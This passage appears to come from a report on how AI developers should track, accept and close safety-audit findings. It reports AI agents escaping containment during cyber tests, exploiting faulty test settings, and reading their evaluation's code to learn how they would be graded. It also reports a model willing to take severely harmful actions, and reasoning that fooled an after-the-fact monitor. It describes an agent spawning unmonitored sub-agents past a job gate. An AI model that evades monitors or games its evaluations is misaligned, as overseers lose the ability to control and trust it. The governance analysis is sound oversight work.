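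Federal practice also separates the person who repairs a system from the senior official who decides whether its remaining risk is acceptable. For a critical finding at an AI developer, the chief executive or a committee of equal rank should make that decision. The repair's owner should not, because accepting the risk would save them the work. Every acceptance also needs an end date, or it becomes a permanent, forgotten exception.

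Without a formal process, people may accept a risk without anyone saying that they are doing so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". That advice may have seemed reasonable given what they knew. But if a named executive had needed to sign for the risk before the evaluation could continue, the executive might have asked what else the agents had been doing.

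Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, a chief audit executive who thinks management has accepted too much risk must raise the matter with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The chief audit executive does not have to solve the problem.

### Why the designer should not be the judge

Developers often ask the assessor how to fix a gap, and the assessor should be allowed to answer. The assessor can say what the repair has to achieve, for example that no agent can run without a monitor, and can describe methods that have worked elsewhere. But it causes problems if the assessor chooses the design.

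Suppose the assessor designs a gate that checks each new job against the register. Three months later, the same assessor tests the gate by submitting unregistered jobs, and it rejects every one. But an agent that already has approval can start a second agent inside its own job, and the gate doesn't check the second agent. The assessor missed this when designing the gate and may well miss it again when testing. A new tester might miss it too, but might also approach the problem differently. The assessor also has a reputation to protect, and reporting the flaw would mean admitting that the developer spent seven weeks on the assessor's own bad idea.

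The same concern applies to Goodfire, which OpenAI hired in November to find and fix faults in models during training. This may produce better models, but someone else should judge whether the fixes worked. In a field with few specialists, a second team within the same firm may be the best available substitute, as long as its members had no part in the design and this is stated in the report.

### After the assessor leaves

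Internal audit has an advantage in follow-up because it is still in the organisation when repairs fall due. According to IIA-Australia's *Audit Action Close Out* (2025), an audit action stays under monitoring until someone formally closes it, and slow action wastes the money spent on the audit. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, advises auditors to agree in advance how they will treat partly finished repairs, when they will escalate overdue ones and who can close an item. It also allows for repairs that management has finished but auditors still need to test over time.

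An outside assessor's contract may end with the report. METR's first agreement to investigate Anthropic's cyber incidents runs for eight weeks, although the two can extend it and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. If an eight-week engagement discovered the 150 workloads in its final week, it would end more than four months before the closure test did. METR and Redwood have not checked OpenAI's patches for the flaws they found in its monitoring system.

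A developer could solve much of this by including a paid return visit in the original contract, before either side knows what the assessor will find. Otherwise, the assessor can hand the closure test to internal audit, and the next year's assessor can start with the old findings and repeat a few of the tests used to close them. Repeating the tests would also show whether internal auditors had been too lenient with their colleagues.

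### Thirty-one open findings

Assessors' ability to return is not enough to ensure that findings are repaired, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after a run on its deposits. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, reviewed its own performance the following month and reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

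Examiners had already criticised the bank's liquidity planning, risk management and board oversight. The Federal Reserve concluded that when its supervisors identified problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. It also found that the bank had changed some of its risk assumptions, which reduced the measured risk without fully fixing the underlying problem. An AI developer could do the same by redefining "workload" to exclude short research jobs, which would lower the number of unmonitored workloads without changing what any agent does.

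The existence of 31 findings doesn't prove that any one of them caused the collapse, and a strict examiner will open more findings than a lax one. But the case is a serious warning against relying on outside assessment alone. Bank examiners can return whenever they like and have legal powers that no AI assessor has, yet their written findings still did not lead to repairs in time.

A count of closed findings can mislead too. A developer that closes 45 minor findings and leaves five critical ones open can tell its board that it has closed 90 per cent. Directors need to know the age and severity of the findings still open, and how many times each deadline has moved.

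### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence in its cyber tests and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, above all those run by third parties. The company had since built a classifier that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person, and had moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It was still correcting faulty settings that models had exploited in its test environments. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until staff could review them or deploy an updated classifier, which the company planned to do "soon".

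The post also describes something close to a closure process. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use. It required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Dismissing a warning closes it with much less effort than repairing the fault, so an assessor should test a random sample of dismissed warnings as well as completed repairs.

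About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria or name the teams that had not yet met them.

In September, Anthropic reported running new monitors against the original incidents, which was a good test of its repairs. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A separate type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic had itself leaned towards a similar explanation in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour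 reckless, so a record that still listed the July explanation as the cause would have pointed to the wrong repair.

Anthropic also measured some of the risk that remains. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, although a simulation may not predict behaviour elsewhere. A risk register would also record who decided that 30 per cent was tolerable for now, and under what safeguards.

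OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in sets out repairs in four areas: research infrastructure, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Its sections headed "Changes made" include both finished work and tools that OpenAI was still developing. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But OpenAI had not yet specified which teams must join the response to a misaligned model, or clarified who decides whether to stop an activity or approve its restart.

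Neither company's August document names a person who owns an open repair or gives a date for finishing one. Both documents also omit the total number of open findings, a list of accepted risks, and an outsider's confirmation that the repairs work. Both companies may keep all of this internally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These resemble milestones, but they are broad and a poor substitute for tracking each known fault until somebody has tested its repair.

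The public also knows little about what boards see. OpenAI says that its Safety and Security Committee, part of its non-profit foundation's board, has reviewed the repair work. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures, and found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. Part-time directors without staff would struggle to check whether 20 repairs had worked, even with a complete and accurate list of them.

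### Whether to publish open findings

There is a strong security case against publishing everything. If the developer announced on 12 October that its research cluster would have no monitor until 30 November, an intruder would have seven weeks to exploit the gap. An agent looking for a way around a monitor could presumably use a published list of open findings too. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code behind their test to work out how it would grade them.

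The argument for publishing findings is that secrecy also protects managers who do nothing about them. On 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that its answers about the cyber incidents were insufficient. He asked whether it could confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones, how it escalated incidents to its leaders, and when it would publish a full report, including METR's findings. He argued that nobody outside the company could test Anthropic's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour without seeing the logs. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI in August for more details of the Hugging Face incident.

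Casar's first question was a good one, since Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident later that month. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could examine its analysis. Publishing the transcript was much safer than publishing an unfixed weakness, because the evaluation was over and the company had changed how it ran such tests.

Timing could settle much of the dispute over publication. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to the public. The developer could add to the public version the number of open findings at each severity level, their age, their original deadlines and how many risks it had accepted. It could publish the technical details once the repair had passed its closure test. This would need a time limit, because otherwise a developer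 could keep a finding secret by never repairing it. When the limit passed, a regulator or the outside assessor could decide whether publication was still too dangerous.

Totals are easy to manipulate because a company can record 150 unmonitored workloads as one finding or 150. They can also make a developer that searches hard for problems look worse than one that doesn't. The assessor should therefore confirm the totals and explain how the company counts findings. For the invented developer, the public entry in October could read: "One critical finding on monitoring, opened on 12 October, interim safeguard in place, repair due on 30 November." An intruder would learn little from this, but a customer could ask in December whether the repair was finished and in March whether it had passed its test.
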